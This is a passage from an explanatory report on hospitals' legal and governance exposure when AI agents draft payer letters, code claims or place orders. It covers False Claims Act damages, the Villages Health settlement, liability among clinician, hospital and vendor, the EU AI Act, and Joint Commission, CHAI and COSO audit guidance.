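Avoiding audits for fear of finding errors is a poor strategy for a hospital, because under the False Claims Act avoiding a check can itself count as knowledge if the hospital is aware of the risk. Damages are normally three times the government's loss, but a court may reduce them to double if the hospital reports what it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation and before any case or known investigation begins, and cooperates fully.

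Suppose the government lost $1 million on 200 infusions because of false letters. Triple damages would be $3 million. The penalties in the 2010 text, $5,000 to $10,000 per claim before adjustment for inflation, would add $1 million to $2 million. Knowingly keeping an overpayment can also create liability, so a hospital that finds such errors needs to resolve any overpayment as well as fix the agent.

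The Villages case shows that a clinician's approval doesn't make an unsupported statement true. Employees of The Villages Health System proposed extra diagnoses for patients' records, and the group added them only after clinicians accepted them. Some of those clinicians had not treated the patient, according to National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*. The group ended both practices involved after a small audit in August 2024 and reported itself that December. In August 2026 it settled allegations under the Act for $541.5 million, 1.5 times the estimated payments for unsupported diagnoses. The government may recover less because the group is bankrupt.

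People proposed the changes in that case, but an agent that drafts medical statements for busy doctors to approve would work similarly. The settlement covered diagnoses from as far back as 2020, so a hospital should expect to need an agent's records for at least six years.

Automated text has also led to a settlement. Rose (2025), a healthcare lawyer, describes a case in which an electronic record contained pre-programmed text that the treating physician did not help write. The law firm Tucker Ellis warns that the government may follow an audit trail to a hospital's coding algorithm, and cites a $23 million settlement by University of Colorado Health. Neither case involved an agent writing to a payer.

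Enforcement may increasingly focus on such tools. Bloomberg Government's *False Claims Act Enforcement in 2026 to Focus on DEI, AI Fraud* describes AI-driven manipulation of health records as a top priority for a federal working group. The group's wording, as O'Melveny quotes it, refers to manipulation of electronic record systems but doesn't mention AI. O'Melveny adds that the health department's inspector general considers some questions sent to doctors through record systems, including AI-generated prompts, potentially abusive. This gives hospitals another reason to have their agents ask which drugs a patient has taken instead of suggesting the answer the payer wants.

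Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026) notes that the government also uses AI to detect fraud, which could make repeated errors easier to find. Proskauer's *False Claims Act Roundup Series Q1 2026* (2026) recommends periodic audits that compare AI-generated codes with the clinical notes. Both law firms sell advice on the risks they describe, but the audit recommendation is sensible regardless.

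### The clinician, the hospital and the vendor

The clinician who signs a letter answers for its medical statements, and could be personally liable for causing a false claim if they knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. It is unfair to hold the clinician responsible for an attachment that the agent changed after approval. In such cases, the stored version of the letter protects both the clinician and the hospital.

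The hospital answers for the system as a whole, since it chose the agent, gave it access and submits the claims. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it. An owner without that authority could see errors rising and be unable to stop the agent.

A hospital is usually bound by an agent's purchase order even if nobody read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The hospital may be able to negotiate a cancellation, but the supplier doesn't have to agree just because an agent made the mistake.

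A vendor could also be liable to the government if it knowingly caused false claims. Usually, its contract with the hospital determines how much of the hospital's loss it must cover. If the contract caps that amount at one year's fees, say $300,000, the hospital will bear most of a $4 million penalty even if faulty software caused every error.

The contract should also give the hospital notice of model changes, prompt notice of incidents, and access to the logs after the contract ends. Some of these terms overlap with guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the guidance recommends that hospitals have stronger audit rights and obtain details of how a vendor tested its tool.

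The European Union's AI Act adds duties such as record-keeping and human oversight for uses on its high-risk list. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that assess risk or set prices in health insurance. An agent that drafts a hospital's prior-authorisation requests or orders its supplies does neither, so it would probably fall outside these categories. A public payer's system for deciding those requests could fall within them, and so might the hospital's agent if it began deciding, on a public authority's behalf, which patients qualified for a treatment.

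### Accreditation and outside checks

The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with CHAI in June 2025, aiming to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. The two bodies published their guidance on 17 September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements, including governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems. The guidance isn't binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It covers operational as well as clinical uses, and National Law Review expects it to influence future accreditation.

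The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training and transparency. At about the same time, CHAI published more detailed playbooks, which more than 100 healthcare organisations helped to develop. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists risk assessments and the management of outside vendors among their subjects.

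The certificate applies to the hospital's practices. The programme doesn't evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026), so a certified hospital could have good policies and still use an agent that makes errors in 5% of its letters.

Financial auditors may want more specific evidence. Under COSO's guidance, how much they need depends on whether the hospital relies on the AI for a financial control. If a clerk approves invoices using only the agent's comparison of orders, receipts and bills, the hospital is relying on the agent and should keep the agent's settings and model version, the reasoning behind any sample, and a record of how staff resolved exceptions. If the clerk repeats the comparison for some of the invoices and documents the result, the hospital may need less evidence about the agent.

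COSO also lists independent validation as an option, especially for high-risk uses and outside vendors' systems. The Duke and Intermountain results described earlier were self-reported. An independent auditor could choose the letters, compare them with the charts and publish the errors along with the successes. The inspector general's audits of veterans' hospitals checked stock records in a similar way, by counting what was on the shelves.
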